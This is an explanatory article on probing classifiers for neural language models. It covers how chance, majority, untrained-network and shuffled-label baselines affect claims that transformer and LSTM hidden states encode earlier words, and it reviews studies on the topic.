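# Chance baselines and alternative explanations in claims that transformer hidden states encode earlier input

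## What a probe measures and what "above chance" means

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network carries in its internal activity. A researcher feeds text to a trained network, records the numbers it computes along the way, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from those numbers alone. The property might be a word's part of speech, a sentence's sentiment, or which word appeared several places earlier. If the probe beats chance, the researcher usually concludes that the network "encodes" the property.

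Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2022) traces probing to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. Probing has since become a standard tool for studying language models, but it has also drawn much criticism. A good part of that criticism concerns the words "chance" and "encodes", which researchers use in several senses, often without saying which.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

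A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. It also uses each token's position in the computation. A stack of layers then processes the vectors, and each layer takes in and outputs one vector per token. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, draw the network as a row of columns, one per token, with perhaps 12 to 96 layers in each.

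A hidden state is the network's vector for one token position after one layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) described the original transformer, in which each hidden state has 512 numbers and the stack has six layers. A 20-token sentence therefore produces 120 hidden states, and a researcher can probe any of them.

Each layer has two working parts, attention and a feed-forward network (MLP), and both add their output to the vector that is already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

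$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the hidden states after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the same vectors once attention has added its share. The feed-forward network treats every position separately. Attention is thus the only route by which an earlier word can reach the hidden state of a later one.

To update position $i$, the layer multiplies the vector there by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vector at each available position $j$ by two further matrices to get a key and a value. The match between query and key gives a score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

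$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

If the attention weight from "he" to "Omar" is 0.6 in the sentence "Omar missed the train because he overslept", then the value vector of "Omar" has weight 0.6 in the sum that attention adds at "he". A classifier that reads only the hidden state at "he" may therefore be able to tell that the name was Omar and not Peter. Real layers run several such computations in parallel, and the next layer can move the same information again.

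This mechanism doesn't require training. With random matrices, the weights are arbitrary, but the output is still a mixture of vectors from earlier positions, and a probe may be able to unmix it.

### The causal mask

Most large language models are trained to predict each token from the ones before it. The task would be trivial if the hidden state at position $i$ could draw on token $i+1$. A causal mask prevents this by setting the attention score $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $j$ is later than $i$. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, later positions get a weight of exactly zero. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) states as a proposition that, with this mask, the output at position $i$ depends only on inputs $1, \ldots, i$.

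The proposition covers one layer, and induction extends it to every layer. The input vector at a position depends only on the token there. If, after some layer, the vector at every position depends only on tokens up to that position, then the same is true after the next layer, because that layer computes its vector for position $i$ from the vectors at positions 1 to $i$. Two texts that share their first ten tokens therefore have the same first ten hidden states at every layer, whatever comes afterwards.

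Even when a causal mask prevents a hidden state from depending on later tokens, a probe can predict a later token better than chance because language is predictable. For example, "York" often follows "New". Likewise, a probe at "York" can identify "New" as the preceding word even if attention has transferred no information from it, because "New" often precedes "York". Models such as BERT have no causal mask, so their hidden states can depend on words on both sides.

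### The steps of a probing experiment

Imagine a researcher who wants to know whether a model's hidden states carry the identity of an earlier word.

1. The researcher chooses the property and labels the examples. Here each text contains one of thirty animal names, and the label is that name.
2. The researcher runs every text through the model and stores one hidden state, from a fixed layer and a fixed position, say five tokens after the name. The model's weights stay frozen.
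3. The researcher divides the examples into a training set and a test set.
4. The probe learns from the training set. A linear probe computes one score per label, $Wh + b$, and picks the highest. With 512 numbers in the hidden state and thirty labels, it has 15,390 adjustable parameters.
5. The researcher measures how often the probe is right on the test set, and compares the result with a baseline.

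Researchers often take too little care in dividing data into training and test sets. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probes for the number of characters in a word, and no word in its test set occurs in its training set, so a probe that had only memorized a count for each word would score at chance. In the animal task, the word is itself the label, so the same words must appear in both sets, and the researcher can only keep the surrounding sentences separate.

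Belinkov points out that a probe's score depends on the probe, the probe's dataset, the model, and the model's training data. He gives the example of a score of 87.8, which can't be judged high or low without a comparison.

### A worked example: thirty words, 1,000 test items

Suppose first that the thirty names are equally common. A predictor that picks one at random is right 1 time in 30, or 3.3%, which is called uniform chance. In a finite test, its score will vary around that figure, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error for language model evaluations as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ is the number of independent items. With $p = 1/30$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the standard error is 0.57 percentage points.

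If the probe scored 5%, it would be 2.9 standard errors above chance, and a random guesser would do as well fewer than one time in 200. The result would be significant by the usual conventions, but the effect would be tiny. The probe would get 50 items right, where guessing would get about 33. A predictor that could read off the answer for 1.7% of the items and guessed on the rest would score the same. Significance means that the score is probably not due to sampling chance, and with a large enough test set, almost any trace of information will be significant.

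Small test sets have the reverse problem. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for brain-imaging research, warns that chance levels are theoretical values for infinite data. It cites a demonstration that classifiers can reach 70% on a small two-class data set whose labels carry no information. One remedy is to compute the number of correct answers that a guesser would exceed only 5% of the time. For 300 trials with three equally common classes, *A high-precision synchronization and centroid-based framework for single-trial decoding*, a study of heard speech, puts that threshold at 115 correct, or 38.3%, compared with uniform chance of 33.3%. The same calculation for the animal task gives 44 correct out of 1,000, or 4.4%. A study that tests many layers and positions needs a stricter threshold, because with enough tests one will pass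 by luck.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If the 1,000 items come from fifty documents, errors within a document tend to be correlated, and the true standard error is larger than the formula gives. Miller found it to be three times as large on one reading-comprehension benchmark. If the same were true of the animal task, a score of 5% would be only one standard error above chance.

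Now suppose some names are more common than others, and "dog" is the right answer for 12% of the items. A predictor that ignores the hidden state and always answers "dog" scores 12%, which is called the majority baseline. A probe that scores 15% has 4.5 times the accuracy of uniform chance but is only 3 percentage points above the majority baseline. Calculating uniform chance requires only the list of labels, while the majority baseline also requires their frequencies. Picking labels at random in proportion to their frequency uses the same information as the majority baseline, but would score only about 4% if the other 29 names share the remaining items equally.

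Whether the 3-point gain looks real depends on how the researcher compares the two predictors. Treated as separate measurements, 15% and 12% differ by 3.0 points with a 95% interval of about plus or minus 3.0, which is borderline. But both predictors answered the same items, and Miller recommends analysing the difference item by item. If the probe was right on 90 of the 120 "dog" items and on 60 others, the interval shrinks to plus or minus 1.9 points, and the gain, though small, is clearly above zero.

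### Chance on other scales

Researchers often choose a measure whose chance level does not depend on label frequencies. *Metrics and scoring*, in the scikit-learn documentation, gives the chance levels for balanced accuracy and $R^2$. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) applies to two-class tasks in which the probe outputs a graded score.

| Measure | What it computes | Score without information |
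|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of items labelled correctly | 1/K for K equally common labels; otherwise up to the share of the commonest label |
| Balanced accuracy | Share correct within each class, averaged over the classes | 1/K, whatever the frequencies |
| AUROC | Probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one | 0.5 |
| $R^2$ | 1 minus the squared error, divided by the squared error of always predicting the mean | 0 for predicting the mean; worse predictions go below 0 |

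In the animal task, always answering "dog" gets a balanced accuracy of 3.3%, since it is right on every item of one class and wrong on every item of the other 29. Balanced accuracy therefore corrects for label frequency, but it doesn't control for what a predictor could infer from the text.

An earlier study reported that hidden states of the model Llama-2 predict the coordinates of named places. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) predicted the coordinates from counts of short letter sequences in the names, without a language model, and reached an $R^2$ of 0.61 for places around the world. Zero is therefore the wrong reference point for judging the earlier study's probes. Those probes did beat the spelling baseline, closing 63 to 77% of the gap between it and a perfect score.

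In another case, a baseline predictor outscored the probe. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Researchers had probed it for the colour of the disc on each square, and a linear probe scored 0.74, where chance was 0.46. Garg built a predictor that recorded who had placed each disc but ignored later flips, and it scored 0.80. The linear probe's score could therefore be reached without tracking flips. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg had labelled the discs "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. With those labels, a linear probe reaches 0.99, against a baseline that Garg puts at 0.81, so the hidden states do encode the flips, but in a different format from the one the first linear probe looked for.

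Garg expresses such results by dividing the gain over the baseline by the largest possible gain. The animal probe, at 15%, achieves 12% of the possible gain over uniform chance and 3.4% of the possible gain over the majority baseline.

### Four meanings of "encodes"

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that some function, however complicated, could recover the property from the hidden state. This tells us little about a deterministic model. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that the complete input constrains every subsequent activation, so hidden states can only keep, lose or rearrange information that was already in the input. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* makes a comparison with a camera. A network can be trained to recognise objects in the camera's pictures, but nobody concludes from this that the camera has learned to recognise objects.

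A probe tests the narrower claim that the property is decodable from the hidden states. By Stanford NLP's definition, this means the hidden states have features that predict the property, and a specified family of functions can extract them after a specified kind of training on specified data. The predictions must also hold up on new examples and beat those from a baseline representation. Changing any of these conditions can change the result, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the property is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026) treats a negative result as showing only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network.

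Many papers also take above-chance accuracy to mean that the model learned during training to track the earlier word or the state of the board. Accuracy on the trained model cannot establish that by itself, because attention mixes earlier tokens into later positions even with random weights. The relevant comparison is an untrained-network baseline, which applies the same probe to a network of the same design whose weights are wholly or partly random. Belinkov's review cites several studies in which a probe decoded a good deal of information from such networks.

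The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, meaning that its output depends on it. Barez and colleagues say that probing alone cannot support this claim, because a hidden state may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To show use, a researcher has to intervene by changing the hidden state and observing the output. A model can also use information that training did not create. For example, a token's own identity reaches the upper layers of a randomly initialized network because each layer adds to the vector from the layer before, and a trained model could hardly do without that information.

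### What else could produce the score

Five rival explanations recur in the literature on probing.

- Label frequency: the probe favours common labels and beats uniform chance without reading anything from the hidden state.
- Memorisation by the probe: it stores a label for each word it meets in training, which researchers can measure with control tasks, where every word has a random but fixed label.
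- Information already in the input vectors: the probe would do as well on the token vectors before the first layer.
- Correlated position or text: the label goes together with something easier to read, such as the distance from the start or a telltale phrase.
- Computation by the probe: the hidden state holds only the ingredients, and a flexible probe works out the property from them.

The shuffled-label control, a common safeguard, addresses only the first of these. The researcher permutes the labels among the examples, retrains the probe and looks at the score. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every shortcut, as well as the link between the labels and the hidden states, so a probe that relies on a shortcut easily passes. The shuffled score is also not always at the theoretical chance level. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of models that process video, shuffled labels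 within groups of examples. The shuffled score stayed above chance where the groups differed in how often each label occurred and the probe could identify an example's group from the hidden state.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses two controls to test a probe that predicts, from the hidden states of a 70-billion-parameter model, which kind of response the model gives to a prompt. The probe's balanced accuracy peaks at 0.866, and in the upper layers it beat all 200 runs with shuffled labels, which rules out luck. But the same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a much smaller model that had never produced these responses, because the prompts behind one kind of response were more ambiguous. What the smaller model encodes about the prompt does not account for the remaining 14 points, though part of that gap may arise because the larger model represents the same text in more detail.

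A probe that beats chance may not beat a stronger baseline. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared its probes with shuffled labels, a random projection to 64 dimensions, and a predictor given only the words of each scenario. The probes consistently beat the shuffled labels and generally beat the random projection. Their results against the words-only predictor varied with the model and the layer.

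## Untrained recurrent networks that recall neighbouring words better than trained ones

Much of the early research on probing was on recurrent networks, the standard language models before transformers. A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time, updating a vector at each word. It has no direct access to earlier positions, so anything it retains about earlier words must be in that vector. By 2018 several groups had found that probes could recover parts of speech from recurrent networks trained to translate, and they concluded that the networks had learned this information. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, ran the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

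### The experiment

Zhang and Bowman trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a common type of recurrent network, on four objectives: predicting the next word (language modelling), translating from English into German, predicting the next sentence (skip-thought), and reproducing the input sentence (autoencoding). They took all the training text from one collection, in portions of 1 to 63 million sentences, to keep the genre the same across objectives. They left another LSTM untrained, with random word vectors and with weights set randomly between −0.1 and 0.1.

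Most of the networks had two layers and processed each sentence in both directions, so a word's hidden state could depend on the words on either side. The best language model joined the hidden states of a forward and a backward model.

The probe was a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. It received the hidden state of a single word and performed one of three tasks.

- Part-of-speech tagging: choose among 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, for words from the *Wall Street Journal*.
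- CCG supertagging: choose among 1,327 tags from combinatory categorial grammar, which specify how a word combines with its neighbours. A transitive verb, for example, gets a tag that calls for an object on its right and a subject on its left.
- Word identity: name the word a fixed number of steps away. In "I love NLP", a probe for two steps back has to name "I" from the hidden state at "NLP". The candidates were about 1,000 words of middling frequency.

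For the two tagging tasks, the baseline was each word's most frequent tag in the probe's training data. This is an input-only baseline that a look-up table could achieve. Zhang and Bowman also repeated the tagging experiments with 10% and 1% of the labelled sentences. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the baseline, the first layer of the untrained network (the better of two random versions), and the better layer of the bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences.

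| Task | Labels used | Most frequent tag | Untrained | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | all | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| CCG | all | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| CCG | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| CCG | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

Both networks score far above uniform chance, which is 2.2% for 45 tags, so the word baseline is a much more informative comparison. With all the labels, the language model gains 7.0 points over that baseline on parts of speech, and the random network gains 3.9. On CCG tags the gains are 21.5 and 13.8 points. The untrained network therefore provides more than half of what the trained hidden states add to a word's own identity. It also slightly outperforms a trained language model that reads only from left to right, which scores 84.9% on CCG tags, presumably because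 that model cannot use the words that follow.

### What changes with fewer labels

With 1% of the labels, the probe learns from only a few hundred sentences. The untrained network then falls below the look-up table on both tasks, while the language model loses 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on CCG tags.

Rankings can also reverse. An autoencoder trained on 63 million sentences scores 91.7% on parts of speech with all the labels, below the untrained network, but 80.6% with 1% of the labels, above the untrained network. Which of the two encodes parts of speech better therefore depends on the amount of labelled data.

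Training the probe on fewer labels is an easy control, and it separates trained from untrained networks much more clearly than using the full data set. But the resulting gap combines what training teaches a network about individual words with what it teaches about context. Zhang and Bowman also probed the word vectors that enter the first layer, which contain no information about neighbouring words. With 1% of the labels, the language model's word vectors score 89.7% on parts of speech and the random ones 79.5%. About half of the 20-point gap between the two networks therefore exists before either processes any context. Trained word vectors place similar words close together, so a probe can apply what it learns about one word to similar words absent from its training data, whereas with random vectors it has to learn each word separately.

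The change in tagging accuracy from the word vectors to the first layer shows the effect of context. Accuracy rises by 5 points in the language model but falls by 5 in the untrained network, so mixing in neighbouring words through random weights makes a word harder to tag when labels are scarce.

### The memorisation hypothesis

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network did well when the probe had many labelled training sentences because the probe could identify the neighbouring words from the hidden state and memorise the tag for each combination. For example, if the hidden state for "run" reveals that the previous word was "the", the probe can give the right tag as long as its training data included "the run" with "run" tagged as a noun. Tens of thousands of sentences will include many such pairs, but several hundred will include few.

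The word-identity task tests the first step of the hypothesis, that a probe can easily recover neighbouring words from the untrained network. As predicted, probes identified nearby words more accurately from the untrained networks than from any trained one, although the best trained networks gave better tagging results. Zhang and Bowman concluded that the trained networks' tagging scores reflect syntactic features and can't come merely from a probe that recovers the neighbours.

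The argument is good but indirect. It shows that the untrained network contains what a probe would need to memorise, but not that the probe used it. The trained networks may also still hold the neighbouring words in a form that this probe could not learn to read.

This result weakens claims about earlier input more than the tagging scores do. A probe can identify nearby words from a trained LSTM's hidden states, but it does better with an untrained network's. The same may not hold for transformers, because attention gives them a different route to earlier words.

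Patterns across layers should also be compared with those in untrained networks. In both trained and untrained networks, the first layer was better for identifying a word's immediate neighbours, and the second tended to be better for more distant words. Zhang and Bowman also built random networks with up to four layers, and the higher layers again held relatively more information about distant words. Stacking layers is therefore enough to produce this pattern, but someone who saw it only in a trained network might think the network had learned a hierarchy from local detail to wider context.

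### Why a random network stores its recent input

Engineers had exploited this behaviour for years. Lukoševičius and Jaeger, in *Reservoir Computing Approaches to Recurrent Neural Network Training*, trace the idea to 2001, when Wolfgang Maass and Herbert Jaeger independently proposed leaving a recurrent network random and training only the part that reads its output. The random network, called the reservoir, updates its state $x_n$ from the current input $u_n$ and its previous state:

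$$x_n = f(W_{\text{in}}\, u_n + W x_{n-1}).$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W$ are fixed random matrices and $f$ is a simple non-linear function. The trained part is usually a linear regression on $x_n$. A linear probe on a frozen network has the same setup, but researchers use it to draw conclusions about the network rather than to produce a useful output.

The reason it works is easiest to see without the function $f$ and with one number, $s_n$, as the input at each step. If $v$ is the vector that feeds this number into the network, then

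$$x_n = v s_n + W v\, s_{n-1} + W^2 v\, s_{n-2} + \dots$$

Each input lies along its own direction, with $v$ for the current input, $Wv$ for the one before, and so on. A linear readout can recover any one of the inputs as long as these directions are distinct enough.

A two-unit network is enough to show both the memory and its limit. Let $v = (1, 0)$, and let $W$ rotate the state by 90 degrees and shrink it to 80% of its length. After the inputs $a$ and $b$, the state is $(b,\ 0.8a)$, and a probe recovers $a$ by multiplying the second number by 1.25. After a third input $c$, the state is $(c - 0.64a,\ 0.8b)$. A probe can still recover $b$ from the second number, but no probe can separate $a$ and $c$ because they are combined in the first.

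In *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, White, Lee and Sompolinsky work out the general limit on recall in linear networks. They score recall of the input $k$ steps back as $m(k)$, from 0 for no reconstruction to 1 for perfect reconstruction. For $N$ units and no noise, these scores add up to exactly $N$, and noise lowers the total. For networks whose random matrix only rotates and shrinks the state, they derive a recall score that declines the further back the input is. For more general random matrices, their simulations show that usable memory does not grow in proportion to the number of units, because recovering old inputs would require enormous readout weights.

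A few words may not exhaust a network of this size, even though each word is a vector with hundreds of numbers. *Distributed Sequence Memory of Multidimensional Inputs in Recurrent Networks* (2016) shows that the memory a network needs can depend mainly on how much information the inputs carry, and only logarithmically on their dimension. Identifying one word in a vocabulary takes far less information than specifying hundreds of arbitrary numbers.

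An LSTM is more complicated than these models, but Zhang and Bowman's untrained one works similarly. A gate sets what fraction of the old memory survives each step. With small random weights and no bias, that fraction stays close to one half, so each step keeps about half of the old memory and adds a random mixture of the new word and the previous hidden state. The traces of earlier words shrink, but the network has not learned to erase them.

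Training a language model favours information that helps predict the next word, and the exact identity of a word several places back often helps little. This plausibly explains why the trained networks scored lower than the untrained ones, though Zhang and Bowman did not test it.

### Untrained sentence encoders

The same year, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What You Can Cram into a Single Vector*, included untrained networks in a study of sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into one vector. Their word-content task is to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contains. Like Zhang and Bowman's task, it tests memory, but the word's position doesn't matter. Their best untrained encoder was an LSTM that reads in both directions and uses max pooling, which sets each dimension of the sentence vector to its largest value at any word. Unlike Zhang and Bowman's network, it received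 word vectors already trained on a large body of text.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, extended the work on random encoders with a random LSTM, a reservoir of the kind described above, and a simpler encoder that multiplied each word vector by a random matrix and pooled the results, ignoring word order. The table compares their scores with those of Conneau and colleagues on four tasks: naming the word, detecting two swapped neighbours, identifying the sentence's main constituents, and detecting that a random noun or verb has replaced the original. The two studies used different word vectors and vector sizes, so small differences between their scores mean little.

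| Predictor | Word content | Swapped words | Main constituents | Replaced word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Conneau and colleagues* | | | | |
| Majority baseline | 0.5 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| Average of the word vectors | 91.6 | 50.8 | 68.1 | 54.2 |
| Untrained LSTM, max pooling | 88.8 | 70.6 | 71.8 | 73.3 |
| Same LSTM, trained on English–French translation | 58.3 | 73.7 | 81.9 | 73.2 |
| *Wieting and Kiela* | | | | |
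| Random projection | 97.1 | 49.8 | 71.3 | 49.5 |
| Random LSTM | 94.1 | 55.2 | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Reservoir | 92.4 | 62.9 | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| InferSent (trained) | 93.5 | 57.3 | 78.2 | 53.0 |

On word content, the untrained LSTM scores 30 points higher than the one trained to translate and 88 points above the majority baseline. It still scores slightly lower than a plain average of the word vectors, which involves no network.

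Training does not always lower this score. When Conneau and colleagues used the LSTM's last hidden state instead of max pooling, the untrained version scored 43.8% and the translation-trained one 55.6%. An untrained convolutional network scored 17.1%, and translation training raised this to between 41% and 52%. Even with max pooling, the score rose during translation training but ended far below the untrained level, so most of the loss must have come early. How much an untrained network retains depends heavily on its design, so a baseline from one design can't be used for another.

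Wieting and Kiela also compared their random encoders with two trained ones, InferSent and SkipThought, on ten practical tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. InferSent, which was trained on human-labelled sentence pairs, beat the best random encoder by 1.7 points on average. SkipThought, which took about a month to train, scored 0.4 points below the best random encoder, although it used older word vectors. The random encoders' scores depended heavily on their pretrained word vectors, and fell by 5.4 points on average when Wieting and Kiela made those random as well.

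The replaced-word scores are odd because an untrained network has learned nothing about which words belong together, yet it detected the replaced word 73% of the time. Conneau and colleagues attribute this to unidentified biases in the architecture. In Wieting and Kiela's experiments, however, a random LSTM scored no better than chance.

Wieting and Kiela found a flaw in earlier evaluations that may explain the difference. Software processes sentences in batches and pads the shorter ones with zeros. If max pooling includes this padding, any dimension that is negative throughout the sentence becomes zero, and the resulting vector depends on which other sentences were in the batch. In one set of product reviews, 59% of the vectors had such zeros, and 82% of those belonged to positive reviews. A classifier could therefore learn something about the label from the padding. When Wieting and Kiela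 changed the order of the sentences, InferSent's score on a sentiment task fell from 81.6% to 79.9%.

They demonstrated this on sentiment and similar tasks, so the link to the replaced-word task is an inference, but Conneau and colleagues' results support it. Their max-pooled LSTM scored between 73.2% and 73.6% on that task before training and after six of the seven kinds of training, while the version without pooling never exceeded 56%. Because the score changes with the pooling and hardly at all with the training, it probably doesn't measure anything about meaning.

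### Test items the probe has already seen

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argued that such comparisons of trained and random networks had understated the importance of training. If most test items also occur in the probe's training data, the probe can solve them from memory whichever network it is applied to, which hides part of the gap between the two.

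They examined 17 data sets in which a probe classifies a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases, and removed the test items that the probe could solve by memorisation. They compared the transformers BERT and RoBERTa with random versions of the same networks. The table shows BERT's accuracy with a non-linear probe; the scores before filtering are calculated from the relative drops they report.

| Task | Items removed | Trained, before → after | Random, before → after |
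|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (*Wall Street Journal*) | 97.1% | 97.1 → 84.3 | 82.9 → 48.8 |
| Names of people, places, etc. (OntoNotes) | 70.5% | 89.3 → 84.6 | 59.7 → 38.5 |
| Type of grammatical link between two words | 62.2% | 93.2 → 86.9 | 65.2 → 44.1 |
| Whether two words have a grammatical link | 68.0% | 90.1 → 86.7 | 82.3 → 80.1 |
| Relation between two nouns | 3.4% | 65.5 → 65.0 | 26.1 → 26.0 |

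On parts of speech, the gap grew from 14 points to 35. The random networks lost more than the trained ones on 11 of the 17 data sets, which fits Zhang and Bowman's hypothesis. Filtering tests that hypothesis more directly, since it removes the items that a memorising probe would get right. But when the task was to tell whether two words have a grammatical link, the gap stayed small even though filtering removed two-thirds of the items.

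The 35 points may not all reflect knowledge of grammar in context. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say the removed items occur in the training data with only one label. But if that were true of 97.1% of the words, the most-frequent-tag rule should do better than the 89.9% that Zhang and Bowman report for the same newspaper corpus. The filter probably removed every word that appeared anywhere in the training data with the same tag. On either reading, the roughly 1,600 remaining items include the words that were absent from the probe's training data. A random vector for an unseen word carries no information about its tag, while a pretrained vector resembles those of similar words. Some of the widened gap may therefore come from the word vectors, as it did in Zhang and Bowman's experiment with 1% of the labels.

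Differences in what was randomised also complicate the comparison with earlier work. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reported that a recurrent model called ELMo and a randomised version of it often reached similar accuracy. Ray Choudhury and Kalra attribute such results largely to biased test sets. But Voita and Titov randomised only the layers above the word vectors and kept the trained vectors, whereas Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomised everything. A network that keeps its trained word vectors is a much stronger baseline, and comparing against it measures only what training added in the layers that combine words.

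A fully random transformer may be too weak a baseline for claims about context. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) altered the words around the target, for example by shuffling them, and the accuracy of probes on random models changed by less than one percentage point. Those probes evidently relied on the target word itself. A single random network also doesn't show how much the score depends on its particular random weights, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tests trained transformers against many randomised copies.

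## Reading an earlier word from a later token

In a transformer, attention can carry information about a word directly to any later position. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, studied which information reaches which positions. For example, they asked what a probe can recover about the lawyer in "The lawyer questioned the judge" from the hidden state at "questioned" or "judge".

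### Five-word sentences

Klafka and Ettinger generated sentences that all consisted of "the", a subject, a verb, "the" and an object, in that order. Each task had two possible labels for one property of one target word. The noun properties were number (singular or plural), gender (waiter or waitress) and animacy (turtle or car). The verb properties were tense, whether the verb describes a change or a state, and whether it also works without an object, as "melted" does in "the ice melted". Each task had 100 target words, 4,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences. The two labels were equally common, so uniform chance and the majority baseline are both 50%.

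The models were BERT, ELMo and the original 2018 GPT. BERT and GPT are 12-layer transformers, but only GPT has a causal mask. ELMo stacks recurrent networks that process text in both directions. The hidden states came from each model's last layer, and each word position had its own probe, a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units.

Klafka and Ettinger trained each probe 50 times and left out occasional runs that ended at or below chance when the other runs did well. Leaving them out makes the averages slightly too high as a measure of how reliably a probe learns the task, but it hardly affects the conclusion about whether the information is decodable.

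### Two checks for leaks

A probe might predict a property of the subject from the other words. In "The lawyers question the judge", the form of the verb shows that the subject is plural, and "betrayed" normally has an animate subject. Klafka and Ettinger therefore used only past-tense verbs in the noun tasks, which have the same form after singular and plural subjects. For animacy, they accepted implausible sentences such as "The car betrayed the judge".

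To check whether this had worked, they trained the same probes on GloVe vectors. GloVe gives each word the same vector in every sentence, so its vector for "questioned" contains nothing about who did the questioning. These probes did well on the target word and scored at chance on every other word. No other word is enough to predict the answer by itself, so the scores are much easier to interpret than those in Zhang and Bowman's tagging task, where a look-up table already reached 90%.

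The second check used GPT, whose causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones. A probe at a position before the target can therefore succeed only if the earlier words predict the answer or the experiment has a flaw. Probes at all these positions scored at chance.

Chance-level scores were inevitable in the subject tasks because only "the" comes before the subject, and its hidden state is the same in every sentence. The object tasks are more informative because the hidden state at the second "the" can combine information from the subject and the verb. A chance-level score there suggests that the subject and verb together don't predict the object's properties. The GloVe check could not show this because it used one word at a time.

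Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, reused these sentences with Llama models. In the original models, probes did poorly at positions before the target. The researchers then removed the causal mask and trained the models further to use attention in both directions, after which the pattern of scores came closer to BERT's. Because the sentences were the same, the improvement must come from the change to the models and not from clues in the text. However, the modified models' later hidden states seemed to retain less about earlier words.

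### What the later tokens contained

Probes recovered the subject's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly from GPT's hidden states at the verb, the second "the" and the object, though accuracy fell slightly with distance from the subject. With BERT's hidden states, probes could easily decode the subject's number and animacy from most positions, but except on the subject itself, they decoded gender with only about 75% accuracy, which is halfway between chance and perfect accuracy in a two-way task.

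Oddly, the subject's animacy in GPT was harder to decode at the subject than at later words, although the later words could only have received it from the subject's position. Likewise, the hidden state at the object revealed more about the subject than about the object.

This is probably because Klafka and Ettinger probed the last layer. Later positions draw on an earlier word's hidden states in lower layers but never on its last-layer state, which GPT uses only to predict the next word. Information can therefore disappear from that state after attention has copied it elsewhere. The second-to-last layer gave similar patterns, so if this explanation is right, the loss must begin before the last layer.

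Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, found a similar split in models that have one set of layers for storing context and another for predicting the next token. Linear probes could identify the previous token throughout the storage layers, but not in the later prediction layers.

### Longer distances

Proximity alone doesn't explain the transformers' high scores on the five-word sentences, where the object comes three words after the subject. Klafka and Ettinger also tested longer sentences, such as "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge", where the object comes nine words after the subject. The results for GPT and BERT remained similar, but in ELMo the subject's number became markedly harder to decode at the object.

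The insertions weaken the test for number. "Was" agrees with a singular subject, and a plural subject would need "were", so later hidden states could reveal the number without containing anything from the noun. "Who" might similarly indicate animacy. The example contains no such clue to gender, yet probes could still decode gender from GPT's later tokens.

Klafka and Ettinger suggest the results may indicate some awareness of syntax. But the subject is the second word in both the short and the long sentences, so a model that simply stored the second word would produce the same scores.

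### Naming the word

Klafka and Ettinger also trained probes to identify the subject from 30 candidates, so uniform chance was 3.3%. Both checks held again. Accuracy was far above chance but well below 100%. It was fairly even across the sentence in BERT but fell sharply at the determiners and the object in ELMo. They concluded that the models encode general features of a word more robustly than its identity.

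The two kinds of score aren't directly comparable, because choosing among 30 words is harder than choosing between two labels. More recent results also suggest that accuracy on word identity isn't always low. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences such as "the carpenter will see the magician", with 77 possible subjects. Linear probes on the output of three sentence encoders identified the subject in over 99% of unseen sentences. Accuracy was also high for probes on the hidden state at the full stop in three large language models. These probes were trained on nearly 24,000 sentences, so the lower scores in 2020 may reflect the smaller data set or the older models.

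### Memorised nouns, untrained transformers and use

If the same 100 nouns occur in training and test sentences, each appears in about 40 training sentences. A probe that recognises a trace of "waitress" can then learn to label it feminine. Klafka and Ettinger describe balancing the labels across the two sets, but they do not mention using different nouns in each. Memorisation would undermine the claim that the hidden states represent gender or number as general features, but not the finding that information about the noun reaches later tokens, because the probe still has to recognise the noun.

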